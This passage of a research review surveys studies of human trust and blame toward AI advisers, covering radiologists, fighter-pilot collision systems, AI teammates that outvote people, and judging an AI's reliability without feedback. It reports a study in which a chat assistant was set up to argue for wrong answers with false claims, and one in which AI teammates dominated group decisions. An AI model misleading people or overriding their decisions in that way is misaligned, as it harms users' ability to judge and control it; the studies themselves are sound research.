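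Severe losses also made players more cautious overall. After a score of -4 or worse, players shifted their next strategy further towards defence than they did after a score of +4 or better (p = .043). With milder wins and losses, the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = .135).

Parakh and Feigh interpret the changes as misplaced blame because players corrected the part of the game handled by the attacking AI, even though the defensive AI's advice had done more damage. But players may have kept aircraft in reserve because they had just lost their carrier, not because they blamed the attacking AI. Parakh and Feigh asked for trust ratings after every game but used only players' actions and scores in this analysis.

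Another problem is that the games' difficulty followed a fixed sequence, so a bad result in a hard game was usually followed by an easier game. Some changes in strategy may have been responses to a different enemy. The AIs were also poorly trained in the easy games and fully trained in the others, so players often received the worst advice in the games they were most likely to win. That would make it difficult to learn from the score which adviser deserved trust.

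### How observers divide the blame

People who only hear about a failure may judge it differently from those involved. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could intervene, and each driver could be a human or a machine.

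In some cases, only the secondary driver made a mistake, by taking over when the primary driver was on a safe course. People blamed the secondary driver more, whether human or machine. In other cases, both made a mistake: the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in. When one was a human and the other a machine, people blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may therefore react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and suggest that safety rules may need to come from regulators.

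*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) reports a series of experiments in which observers blamed humans more for an AI's mistake if the machine had a manual mode, even when the person lacked the time or ability to take over, as in a self-driving car crash. The results supported two explanations: observers saw the human as more of a cause of the harm, and they found it easier to imagine that the human could have prevented it. People nevertheless preferred machines with a manual mode, even if the manual mode cost more and the AI mode was more efficient.

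A doctor using a diagnostic aid always has the equivalent of a manual mode, because she can reject its advice. Observers might therefore blame her for a joint error even if no doctor could have made the right diagnosis. She may judge herself the same way, which would help explain the self-blame in the chess study, but neither study of observers tested this.

Observers' blame also differs from users' trust, because blame concerns who is responsible for a past event, while trust concerns whether the AI will help next time. A doctor could excuse an AI's error because the scan was poor, but trust the AI less because most of her scans are poor. Awad and colleagues' finding that people blame machines less after a shared mistake therefore doesn't imply that users lose less trust in an AI after a joint error.

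### When a human expert errs beside an AI

Two experiments from 2026 measured trust in a human expert and trust in an AI separately. In the first, *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played a student planning a course schedule with a human adviser. In half of the versions, the student picked an invalid course and the adviser didn't notice at first. Depending on the version, the adviser then found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI to check, or received an automatic warning from the AI. The student always ended up with a valid schedule.

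People who saw the adviser's mistake rated the adviser lower on expertise, integrity and benevolence, trusted the adviser less and were less willing to return. Their trust in the AI did not change significantly, although the AI had caught the mistake. The results were much the same whether the adviser had asked for the AI's help or the AI had stepped in automatically.

The AI was right whenever it intervened, so these were not joint errors. They are closer to accepted corrections, after which participants in the picture experiment trusted the algorithm slightly more. The advising experiment may have missed a similar gain because each person saw only one interaction and rated the AI afterwards, and different people saw the versions with and without a mistake. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that trust may have varied too little to detect a difference because the AI never failed.

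The trust ratings suggest that people held the adviser responsible for the whole process. An AI's correction shows that the process can recover from an error, but it also draws attention to the person who made the error. This is an inference, since participants were not asked who was responsible.

A second experiment, by Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), repeated the design in a medical setting. The 166 participants imagined they were patients having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in a leg, and watched a technician who either scanned correctly or made a mistake and had to repeat part of the scan. In the combined results of this experiment and the advising experiment, the human expert's errors lowered all eight ratings of the expert. The errors again had much less effect on trust in the AI, and they did not significantly change trust in the expert and AI as a team.

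Whether the AI ran automatically or had to be asked mattered more in the medical setting. Participants thought the technician was more expert when an AI monitored the scan automatically than when the technician worked without AI or had to ask for its help. Asking for help may have looked like doubt, which patients could find more worrying in a technician than students do in a course adviser.

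## Frustration, and the AI seen as an obstacle

A person can be fed up with an AI because it seems incompetent or because it seems obstructive. An incompetent AI gets things wrong, and mistakes on easy questions are especially likely to give this impression. An obstructive AI slows, interrupts or blocks someone who was doing well. For example, a doctor would call her AI aid incompetent if it suggested pneumonia for a broken arm, and obstructive if it kept making her stop to defend correct diagnoses, even if it was usually right.

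Even an accurate aid can be a nuisance if it screens for something rare. Suppose 5 in 1,000 patients have cancer, and an aid detects 90% of cancers and correctly clears 95% of healthy patients. For every 1,000 patients, it flags four or five who have cancer and about 50 who do not. It classifies about 95% of patients correctly, but more than nine in ten of its warnings are false. If each false warning takes two minutes to check, the doctor spends about 100 minutes on them. Whether that time is well spent depends on how many of the cancers she would have missed without the aid.

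### Radiologists who disagreed with their AI

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, watched 40 radiologists work for over 500 hours in three departments of a US teaching hospital, documented more than 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews. The radiologists made an initial diagnosis and then opened the AI's result, which came without an explanation.

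In published tests, the two cancer tools had detected cancer about as well as radiologists, and the bone-age tool had matched radiologists' judgements of "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95% of cases. Yet in all three departments, the AI's result differed from the radiologist's initial answer in most of the cases observed. Confusion and frustration often followed, but the departments dealt with the disagreements differently:

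| Diagnosis | What the AI provided | Working conditions | Usual response to a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Circles around possible nodules | Detailed CT scans that radiologists could re-examine in many ways | Investigated the area and regularly changed the diagnosis |
| Breast cancer | Marks on suspicious areas | Over 100 patients a day, with less than three minutes for each on average | Glanced at the area and dismissed the result |
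| Bone age | An age in years and months | One hand X-ray and a book of standard images | Looked at the same images again and rarely changed the answer |

The breast radiologists complained mainly that the AI got in the way of their work. One called it "just another step for me to do", and another thought its results were not worth the time. With 100 patients a day, even 30 extra seconds for each would add 50 minutes of work. They also complained about its accuracy, because it marked many areas they had already judged harmless.

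The lung radiologists spent extra time on the AI's results too, but most thought it was worthwhile. Nodules are easy to miss, and the AI occasionally found a real one they had overlooked. One afternoon, when the AI's results failed to load, a radiologist messaged and then phoned a technician, worked on another case while she waited, and reluctantly finished her report without the results.

The AI made an easy task harder for radiologists in the bone-age department. They had been enthusiastic about it, but they could not see how it arrived at an age such as "11 years 8 months" when their reference book went up in one-year steps. One radiologist wondered whether the problem was her own ability to read bone ages.

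Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that professionals are more willing to investigate an AI's results if doing so reduces their uncertainty, they have enough time, and they have rich images to check. The departments differed in all three respects, so the study can't show which mattered most. General attitudes towards AI were similar across the departments, so they don't seem to explain the difference. The AI may also have frustrated radiologists by giving a second opinion on every case, when they asked colleagues for one only if they were particularly unsure.

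This evidence comes from observation and interviews, and the researchers did not measure frustration on a scale. They also had no long-term health outcomes, so they couldn't tell whether the breast radiologists were right to ignore the AI. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back because of an area the AI had not marked. After seeing the new images, a colleague judged the area benign. Paying more attention to the AI might have spared the patient the extra tests, but it could also have led doctors to miss cancers in other patients.

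### Needless interventions in the cockpit

A radiologist can ignore a mark on a scan, but an F-16 pilot has less choice when a safety system takes control of the aircraft. When the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up sharply. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, credit it with saving 13 pilots since 2014. The system uses no machine learning, but psychologists have studied it closely as an example of people working with automation.

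*Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from ASASI, an air-safety investigators' society, says the system "met fierce resistance" from pilots despite its potential to save lives. This may be partly because most pilots will never need the system to save them, but any of them could experience a needless intervention. If the system intervenes while a pilot is flying low on purpose, the pilot briefly loses control and may have to abandon the manoeuvre.

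The designers ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", which put avoiding interference ahead of the system's main purpose. They made the system wait until after the point when a pilot would normally have pulled up. Suppose pilots almost always pull up with at least two seconds to spare. A system that acts with three seconds to spare will interrupt many safe manoeuvres, while one that acts with one second to spare will interrupt very few. But waiting also leaves less margin if the system has misjudged the aircraft's height or speed.

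Hobbs and Li warn that users may switch off a system that intervenes needlessly or gives too many false alarms. They cite a study in which one pilot predicted that a single mistake would probably be enough to make pilots turn the collision system off. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) also used interviews to study F-16 pilots' trust during the first year of the research. Such interviews can reveal what annoys pilots, but not how much trust they lose after each needless intervention.

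### Teammates that take over

An AI can also get in the way by contributing too much. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams* describes tests in which teams designed truss bridges. Teams with AI help did better than all-human teams at first, but later lost their lead and sometimes fell behind. The AI especially burdened high-performing teams, which suffered from cognitive overload and misplaced confidence. These teams had the least to gain from the help and still had to put effort into dealing with it.

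*Examining the Impact of Varying Levels of AI Teammate Influence* reports an experiment in which people's performance could stop improving when an AI teammate gradually took more influence over the team's shared resources. People could do better when the AI gave up influence. A highly influential AI also made the work feel more mentally demanding.

An AI may dominate a conversation in a similar way. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (2025) analysed the language of human-AI teams and found that AI teammates often planned and drove the group's decisions, but pushed their agenda in wordy, repetitive language. The analysis covers what the teams said, so it doesn't show how annoyed the human members were.

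### Outvoted by two AI teammates

In most experiments on AI advice, participants can override the AI, but in one by Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), two AI teammates, Alex and Taylor, could outvote the participant. The 175 participants, all undergraduate engineering students, each made 30 bridge-design decisions with the AIs. According to Psychology Today's *When AI Overrules You* (2025), the student and both AIs each proposed a change to the bridge for every decision, then voted, with equal votes. The team adopted the majority's choice and saw whether the result was good or bad. The researchers varied whether the AIs agreed with the student or outvoted them, and how well each AI performed.

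Students did not react with strong negative emotions to losing a vote if the team's choice turned out better than their own. So losing control of a decision does not always make people angry at an AI. But this finding does not cover students who lose a vote despite having the better idea, and they have much more reason to see the AIs as obstructive.

The experiment also can't show that people mind losing a vote to AIs less than losing one to other people, because both teammates were always AIs. Psychology Today cites research linking conflict in all-human teams to negative emotions, but a fair comparison would use the same task and the same votes, with human teammates for half of the participants. The stakes were low too, and an engineer legally responsible for a real bridge might object more strongly to being overruled.

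Changes in the students' self-confidence did not consistently match whether the team's choice was better or worse than their own. Like the chess players, they may have seen only how the final choice turned out, and not how their own proposal would have done.

A short online summary of the Psychology Today article adds that the students' self-confidence rose when poorly performing AIs outvoted them. This is weak evidence because the summary gives no figures. If the summary is correct, this is the opposite of the self-blame in the chess study, perhaps because the outvoted students had not made the final choice themselves.

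Hu, Zhang and colleagues also found that a single low-performing AI could significantly reduce the team's performance. Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose there are only two options, the person is right 60% of the time, and everyone's errors are independent. The majority is right with probability:

ha + hb + ab - 2hab

Here h is the person's accuracy, and a and b are the accuracies of the two AIs. The table gives results for two good AIs, and for one good AI and one poor one. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from the experiment.

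| Accuracy of the two AIs | Team's accuracy | Helpful outvotings in 30 decisions | Harmful outvotings in 30 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 83% | 7.7 | 0.7 |
| 80% and 20% | 57% | 1.9 | 2.9 |

The number of votes a person loses is a poor guide to how obstructive the AIs are. With two good AIs, the person loses about eight votes, and nearly all of these losses help the team. With one poor AI, the person loses only about five, but most of these losses hurt the team, which does slightly worse than the person would alone.

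Professionals may object to giving an AI an equal vote before they have ever lost a vote to it. *Competent but Rigid* (2023) asked teachers whether an AI that scores essays should have the same vote as a teacher. Five strongly opposed this. Three teachers thought AI could not fully match a teacher's ability, and another worried that colleagues in awe of data would defer to the AI. Others wanted the AI's vote to count for less, or set conditions for accepting it. The teachers were imagining this arrangement, whereas the students in the bridge experiment had lost actual votes and seen the results. A person could dislike the idea of an AI having a vote but not mind a particular decision that went well.

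### Conflict with a rival

How people react to a disagreement with an AI may depend on whether they see it as a partner or a rival. *Partner or Rival?* (Ansari and Ghasemaghaei, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 432 employees. It compared high with low conflict between the employee and the AI, cooperative with competitive goals, and critical with non-critical decisions.

Greater conflict caused more cognitive dissonance, the mental discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. The doctor might feel this if she disagrees with the aid but believes both that it is accurate and that she is a good diagnostician. In the experiment, participants who felt more discomfort tended to be less motivated to think the problem through and to cooperate, and more averse to the AI.

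Conflict with the AI caused more discomfort when the decision was critical, and more still if participants saw the AI as a competitor rather than a cooperator. In non-critical decisions, competing and cooperating AIs caused similar discomfort. So the doctor might not mind a rival AI disagreeing with her about how to file a form, but might mind a great deal if it disagreed about a possible clot.

A more capable AI can be a more threatening rival. *Cooperator or Competitor?*, a doctoral thesis (Ansari, 2025), reports two experiments with 759 participants in total. Competitive conflict caused more discomfort than cooperative conflict, and the gap was larger when the AI was highly capable. In cooperative conflicts, a fast, confident AI reduced discomfort. The same accurate AI could therefore reassure a doctor who uses it for a second opinion but unsettle one whose hospital is using it to decide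 how many doctors to keep.

The thesis describes the decisions as scenarios, so participants were probably reacting to imagined situations rather than to an AI that had obstructed their own work. The two publications may also share some participants, in which case they aren't independent evidence. The researchers could vary the amount of conflict but could not directly vary how uncomfortable people felt, so the evidence that conflict raises discomfort is stronger than the evidence that discomfort causes aversion.

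### More steering with a supposed AI

Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, measured what people did while working with a supposed AI. Teams of three flew a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One member steered left and right, another up and down, and the third controlled the speed. In ten teams, all three members were new to the task. In the other twelve, two newcomers flew with "Alice", which the researchers introduced as an advanced AI. Alice was really an experimenter who knew the task well and spoke through a voice changer.

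The teams with Alice passed fewer rings than the all-human teams (p = .0001). Their participants in both steering roles pressed their controls more often (p < .001), although the experimenter playing Alice used the speed control about as often as the human speed pilots. Participants with Alice also spoke less, blinked more and had wider pupils, which Qin and colleagues interpret as signs of higher arousal and either greater mental load or lower engagement.

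Qin and colleagues suggest that the participants pressed their controls more to make up for what they saw as the AI's shortcomings. This fits the idea of an AI as an obstacle, but the study did not measure frustration. The count of presses doesn't distinguish corrections of Alice's flying from ordinary steering. Wider pupils can mean excitement or effort as well as annoyance.

The word "AI" may not be the only cause of the difference. Alice was an expert who used a desktop monitor, while the human speed pilots were beginners in headsets, and Alice may have flown in a way that required more steering. A better test would have the same expert fly with every team, introduced as an AI to half of them and as a person to the rest. The researchers also left out 13 of the 23 all-human teams, eight because of technical problems and five because at least one member did not complete all three sessions.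 They left out only one of the 13 teams with Alice. If the teams that dropped out had been struggling, their absence would make the all-human teams look better.

Trust in Alice rose significantly over the three sessions (p = .0007), and participants' ratings of Alice's helpfulness and leadership caught up with those of the human speed pilots. The difference in performance between teams with Alice and teams with a human speed pilot was not significant in the first session, but teams with Alice did significantly worse in the second and third. So people can come to trust a teammate more while their team continues to do worse than others.

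In a small study by Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, participants' experience of working with an AI also did not match the quality of their work. Twenty professionals had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company, with the help of an AI agent. The data did not show who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute measure. In 11 of the 20 submissions, the model predicted this measure from the same data used to construct it, so the results looked accurate but were meaningless.

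Participants who trusted the agent more were more satisfied and found the work less mentally demanding, but their work did not receive higher ratings. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, which left them with less finished work but a better understanding of it. Some of the interruptions that make an AI feel slow may therefore be useful. The study had only 20 participants, so these relationships are suggestive at best.

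### Different remedies for tools and teammates

If people can find an AI frustrating for different reasons, making it more accurate won't always help. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026), in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, propose that the right remedy depends on whether the user thinks of the AI as an advanced tool or as a humanlike teammate:

| | AI seen as a tool | AI seen as a teammate |
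|---|---|---|
| Typical conflict | Which method to use, or how to weigh the evidence | How to understand the situation, or who has which role and authority |
| Trust involved | Belief that the AI is capable and reliable | The same, plus belief that it is sincere and supportive |
| Proposed remedy | Compare the evidence and methods | Also discuss aims and points of view |

For conflicts with a tool, Matthews and colleagues use the Brunswik lens model, which treats a judgement as a weighted sum of cues:

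judgement = starting value + (weight 1 × cue 1) + (weight 2 × cue 2) + ...

Suppose the doctor and the aid both start with a 5% chance of a clot and add 15 percentage points for sharp pain when breathing in. The doctor then adds 30 points because the patient has just taken a long flight, but the aid adds only 5. Her estimate is 50% and the aid's is 25%. If she can see both sets of weights, she knows they disagree only about the flight, and she could use records of earlier patients to check whose weight is closer to the truth.

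This comparison would not help if she were complaining that the aid had ordered a scan without asking her. Her objection would then be about authority, and she might see the aid as trying to run the case. Matthews and colleagues would have the AI address this kind of conflict through dialogue, explaining what it intends and responding to the person's view of the situation. A rule that the aid must ask before ordering scans might work even better.

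A remedy can also fail because of how the user sees the AI. Someone who treats a conversational AI as a mere tool may never ask about its reasons. Someone who dislikes robots may suspect an AI teammate of trying to dominate, however it explains itself. A user who thinks too highly of an AI teammate may accept its bad advice without discussing it.

Matthews and colleagues call the theory preliminary. They cite a questionnaire in which people rated their trust in robots across 20 imagined security scenarios. Ratings of robots that analysed physical evidence, such as chemical traces, formed a separate factor from ratings of robots that judged people's psychology, though the two were correlated. This supports there being different kinds of trust, but the questionnaire did not test the remedies. Researchers could test them directly by creating both kinds of conflict, trying both remedies on each,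 and checking whether the matching remedy worked better.

The radiology study partly fits the theory. The bone-age radiologists wanted to know which bones the AI had considered, and an explanation might have helped them. Lebovitz and colleagues found that developers could have provided a map of the most important areas of the X-ray, but the hospital's version did not include one. The breast radiologists, however, had less than three minutes per patient, and an explanation could have been one more thing to read. Their complaint about time doesn't fit neatly into either column of the table, and showing them fewer results might have helped more than explaining each one.

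Matthews and colleagues also suggest that a disagreement about a task can become personal when people have to accept a machine's decision. The students in the bridge experiment had to accept the majority vote, yet showed no strong negative emotions when it led to a better result. Having to accept a decision may therefore harm the relationship less when the person can see that the decision helped.

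It is also unclear whether encouraging people to see an AI as a teammate is a good idea. The researcher Harris-Watson, quoted in Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?* (2026), thinks organisations use the word "teammate" because they expect it to improve cooperation, but notes that research has not yet shown any benefit. If Matthews and colleagues are right, the label could even frustrate people more, because they would expect a teammate to be considerate as well as correct.

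## When the correct answer is never shown

Suppose the doctor diagnoses bronchitis, the aid's diagnosis is pneumonia, and the patient never comes back. The doctor will not learn which diagnosis was right. Feedback is late or missing for many other real decisions too. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) points out that a long-term investment takes years to succeed or fail, and that a college can't find out how an applicant it rejected would have done.

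Without feedback, the doctor sees only whether the aid agreed with her. If there are only two possible answers, agreement means that both were right or both were wrong, and she can't tell which. When she overrides the aid, she can't tell whether she was right to. She has to judge the aid by her own answer, which may be wrong.

### What agreement reveals about accuracy

Take a question with two options, and suppose that the aid is no more likely to be wrong when the doctor is wrong than when she is right. Their errors are then independent. If the aid is right with probability a and the doctor with probability h, they are both right with probability ah. They are both wrong with probability (1 - a)(1 - h), and then they also agree, because there is only one wrong answer. So:

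probability of agreement = ah + (1 - a)(1 - h)

Suppose the aid is either good, meaning right 90% of the time, or no better than a coin flip, and the doctor at first thinks the two are equally likely. She is 90% sure of her own answer. A good aid would agree with her with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, and a coin-flip aid would do so with probability 0.5. If the aid agrees, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.5), or 62%. If it disagrees, the chance falls to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.5), or 26%.

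The less sure she is, the less she can learn:

| Chance that the doctor is right | Chance that the aid is good if it agrees | Chance that the aid is good if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64% | 17% |
| 90% | 62% | 26% |
| 70% | 57% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

A doctor who is certain to be right learns as much about the aid as she would from feedback. If she is guessing, she learns nothing about it, because the formula gives 0.5 for any value of a, so even a perfect aid would agree with her only half the time.

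The calculation depends on how often she is right, which she may not know. Suppose she feels 90% sure of her answers but is really guessing. In 20 cases, a good aid will disagree with her about ten times. If she revises her opinion of the aid after each case as though she were right 90% of the time, she will end up thinking it has only a 0.5% chance of being good. An overconfident user can therefore dismiss a good AI without seeing it make a mistake.

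She would also be wrong to treat the rate of agreement as the aid's accuracy. If she is right 70% of the time and the aid 90%, they agree on only 66% of cases, so the aid would seem less accurate than she is.

### When the AI shares the user's mistakes

Independent errors are unlikely when the same misleading symptoms can fool both the doctor and the aid. The table shows how shared errors change the number of agreements in 100 two-option cases, of which the doctor gets 70 right:

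| The aid's errors | Cases the aid gets right | Both right | Both wrong | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of hers | 90 | 63 | 3 | 66 |
| Only in cases she gets wrong | 90 | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Only in cases she gets right | 90 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Exactly the same as hers | 70 | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Suppose a person makes 30 mistakes and is never shown the correct answers. An aid that repeats all her mistakes agrees with her every time, so it looks perfect to her although it can't correct any of them. An aid that could correct all 30 agrees with her least. She would probably trust the first aid most.

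With four possible diagnoses, agreement is better evidence, unless the symptoms point both of them to the same wrong one.

### Learning who to trust without feedback

*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020) proposes that people use agreement in roughly this way, and give more weight to cases where they feel sure of their own answer. The paper calls this the "agreement-in-confidence" heuristic.

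In their first experiment, 46 people saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second and judged which had more. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, heard the opinion of one of four simulated advisers, and answered again. Each adviser was shown as a photo of a face, so participants were judging something closer to a person than an AI. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. Within each pair, one was always right when it sounded sure, while the other's stated confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half received no feedback on individual answers.

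The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants would be right about 71% of the time on their own. Participants should then have agreed, by the formula, with the better advisers on about 62% of trials and with the worse ones on about 54%. A 20-point gap in accuracy therefore becomes a gap of only about 8 points in agreement. Even though each participant met each adviser 100 times, the worse of two advisers would by chance agree with the participant more often than the better one about one time in ten. Weighting each case by confidence should make the comparison more reliable.

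Participants gave higher competence ratings to accurate advisers (p = .003) and to advisers whose confidence matched their accuracy (p = .001). Neither effect differed significantly between people with and without feedback, and Pescetelli and Yeung conclude that people can learn how good an adviser is without being shown the answers. These ratings are not very strong evidence for that, though. Among the 23 people without feedback, neither effect was quite significant on its own (p = .07 for accuracy and .05 for calibration), and a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference between the groups.

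In two further experiments, the advice depended on the participant's initial answer, so agreement no longer reflected accuracy. This distorted participants' ratings of the advisers and the advisers' influence, in different ways for people with and without feedback. In computer simulations of larger groups, the same heuristic could produce lasting clusters of people who shared biases and trusted each other.

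### Agreement with a machine-learning model

Lu and Yin tested the idea with a computer model as the adviser. Online participants predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again, then saw the model's prediction and made a second prediction. Participants in the first experiment never received information about the model's performance.

Lu and Yin ran a pilot study with 315 people to find questions on which most people felt sure and gave the same answer. The first 20 questions were all of this kind, although the popular answer was sometimes wrong. The model gave the popular answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them, depending on the group. Lu and Yin then measured how willing participants were to follow the model on ten more questions, and found that the level of earlier agreement had a significant effect.

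In a second experiment, participants learned the model's overall accuracy after the first 20 questions. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025), which reuses the data, lists combinations of 50% or 80% agreement with 50% or 80% accuracy. Once participants knew the accuracy, their reliance depended mostly on it and little on earlier agreement. So people seem to judge accuracy by agreement when they have no better measure.

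This is an improvement, but they may be dropping too much. Two equally accurate models can differ greatly in how many of a person's mistakes they could correct, and their rate of agreement with that person distinguishes them.

A third experiment varied how sure participants felt when they agreed with the model and when they disagreed. Disagreements on questions they felt sure about reduced reliance if they had also felt sure on most of the questions where they agreed, but made no difference if they had felt unsure on most of those. The formula doesn't predict this, since a confident disagreement should count against the model in either case. Agreement on uncertain questions may have given participants little trust to lose.

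Lu and Yin warn that people who don't know their own biases may rely too much on models that share those biases and too little on models that would complement their judgement.

### An assistant that is always wrong

The studies of dots and dating suggest that people can get some idea of an adviser's quality without feedback. Jones and colleagues found no sign of this in how much people relied on a chat assistant, even when the assistant had been wrong every time.

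Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's initial answer.

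The first experiment had 123 students, who learned the correct answer after each conversation. The second had 128 students, who did not. In both, the fifth conversation was about a question on which the student felt unsure. In the third experiment, 420 students were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not, and the last question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. This made students much harder for the assistant to persuade, and any who adopted its answer were misled. Some students in this experiment saw only a one-line hint with the assistant's answer instead of a conversation.

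The table shows how many students adopted the assistant's answer on the last question:

| Last question and form of advice | Assistant's earlier record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, conversation | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Student unsure, conversation | Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Student unsure, conversation | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Student sure and correct, conversation | Always right | 67% | 38% |
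| Student sure and correct, conversation | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| Student sure and correct, one-line hint | Always right | 25% | 19% |
| Student sure and correct, one-line hint | Always wrong | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times, whereas with feedback the assistant's record made a large difference. In the third experiment's conversations, the always-wrong assistant was slightly more persuasive, 48% to 38%, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .35).

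Feedback did not fully protect students from wrong advice. Those who were unsure of their answer still adopted the always-wrong assistant's view 61% of the time, although they rated their willingness to follow its advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7. People without a good answer of their own may follow an adviser they distrust.

Reliance was high from the beginning. In the first experiment, students adopted the half-right assistant's answer in 77% of disagreements in the first conversation and 54% in the fourth. For the always-wrong assistant, the share fell from 56% to 35%. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, reliance did not change systematically over the conversations. Jones and colleagues conclude that people trust these assistants at first and lose that trust only when they see evidence of errors.

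In the third experiment, students who received feedback followed the always-right assistant more than students who didn't (67% vs. 38%), which complicates this account. Seeing that the assistant had been right seems to have increased their reliance on it. Feedback had also shown them that two answers they had felt sure about were wrong, so lower self-confidence may explain some of the increase.

### Noticing false claims without losing trust

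Students without feedback resisted some of the assistant's false claims. In the third experiment's first four conversations, they adopted its answer in 81% of disagreements when it was correct and in 48% when it was false. With one-line hints, students adopted its answer in 25% of disagreements when it was correct and in 32% when it was false, so they seem to have noticed weaknesses in the arguments rather than in the answers.

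The students did not carry this over to the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that they felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. Their opinions of it changed slightly more than their behaviour did. In the second experiment, students without feedback thought the always-right assistant had made incorrect statements less often than the always-wrong one (3.0 versus 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they relied on both equally.

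Participants' ability to resist false claims also depended on their confidence. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a participant with 90% confidence was about 17 percentage points more likely to accept the AI's argument if it was correct than if it was wrong, compared with only about 1 point at 50% confidence. People often ask an AI about things they don't know, so they will often lack the confidence that helped these participants.

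Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy on these questions. Participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. If the doctor is right only 55% of the time, agreement should raise her estimate of the chance that the aid is good from 50% to 52%, not 62%. The researchers chose questions that many people get wrong, so confidence is probably more useful in everyday decisions.

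### Why the results conflict

The design of the chat experiments explains much of the conflict with the earlier studies. In the first four conversations, students had been right on two questions and wrong on the other two, and had felt sure about all four. The always-right assistant agreed with them on the two they had got right, and the always-wrong assistant on the two they had got wrong, so students saw two agreements and two disagreements with either assistant. In the formula, h was 0.5, so agreement carried no information about the assistant's accuracy.

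In the dots experiment, by contrast, better advisers agreed with participants more often, and Lu and Yin varied how often their model agreed. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they may have prevented participants from learning from agreement. Their results show that people failed to find another way to judge the assistant, although they could read its arguments and question it, but they don't show that people ignore agreement.

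Two-option answers may have made it harder to judge advisers without feedback. Jones and colleagues cite a study by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) in which people learned, without feedback, which advisers were better at dating historical events. An adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450 is obviously unreliable, even to someone who doesn't know the exact year. A wrong answer to a two-option question is weaker evidence that an adviser is unreliable, and a chat assistant can make it sound reasonable.

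The students also had less practice than participants in the dots experiment, who met each adviser 100 times. The students had only four conversations before the last one and earned no money for correct answers. With more practice or higher stakes, they might have learned to tell the assistants apart.

### Human advisers in the same task

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared an AI with human advisers, who were played by other participants. Both the AI and the human advisers had to argue for an assigned answer, and the adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations. The 263 US adults who received advice all got feedback, so the comparison doesn't show how people judge human advisers without feedback.

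Over all conversations, including those in which the adviser supported the participant's initial answer, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, the AI succeeded 83% of the time and humans 50%, before either had any record. By the last conversation, a perfect record had helped the AI but not the humans:

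| Adviser's earlier record | Adopted the AI's answer | Adopted the human's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 90% | 51% |
| Right half the time | 55% | 45% |

The difference between human advisers with good and mixed records could easily be due to chance (p = .50), but the record mattered significantly more for the AI (p = .002).

People may see past performance as a better guide to future performance for an AI than for a human. But the human advisers were not experts, and many didn't understand the answer they had to defend. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when arguing for a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. A participant could therefore learn that a human adviser had been right and still be unimpressed by the explanation.

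The label "AI" is also unlikely to explain the result. Participants were not told what kind of adviser they had, and about half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI. Those who thought it was an AI adopted its answer about as often as those who thought it was human.

### Mistakes that look obvious to the user

A user who never sees the correct answer can still become convinced that an AI has made a mistake, as a doctor would if her diagnostic AI suggested pneumonia for a broken arm. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, dismissing an AI's advice once had little clear effect on how often people changed their next estimate. The experiment also measured the size of those changes.

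The 377 participants viewed 160 photos and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. They then saw an AI's prediction of whether the person was over or under 21, and could revise their estimate. They never learned anyone's age. The AI was correct about 76% of the time, while participants' initial estimates were on the correct side of 50% for about 62% of photos.

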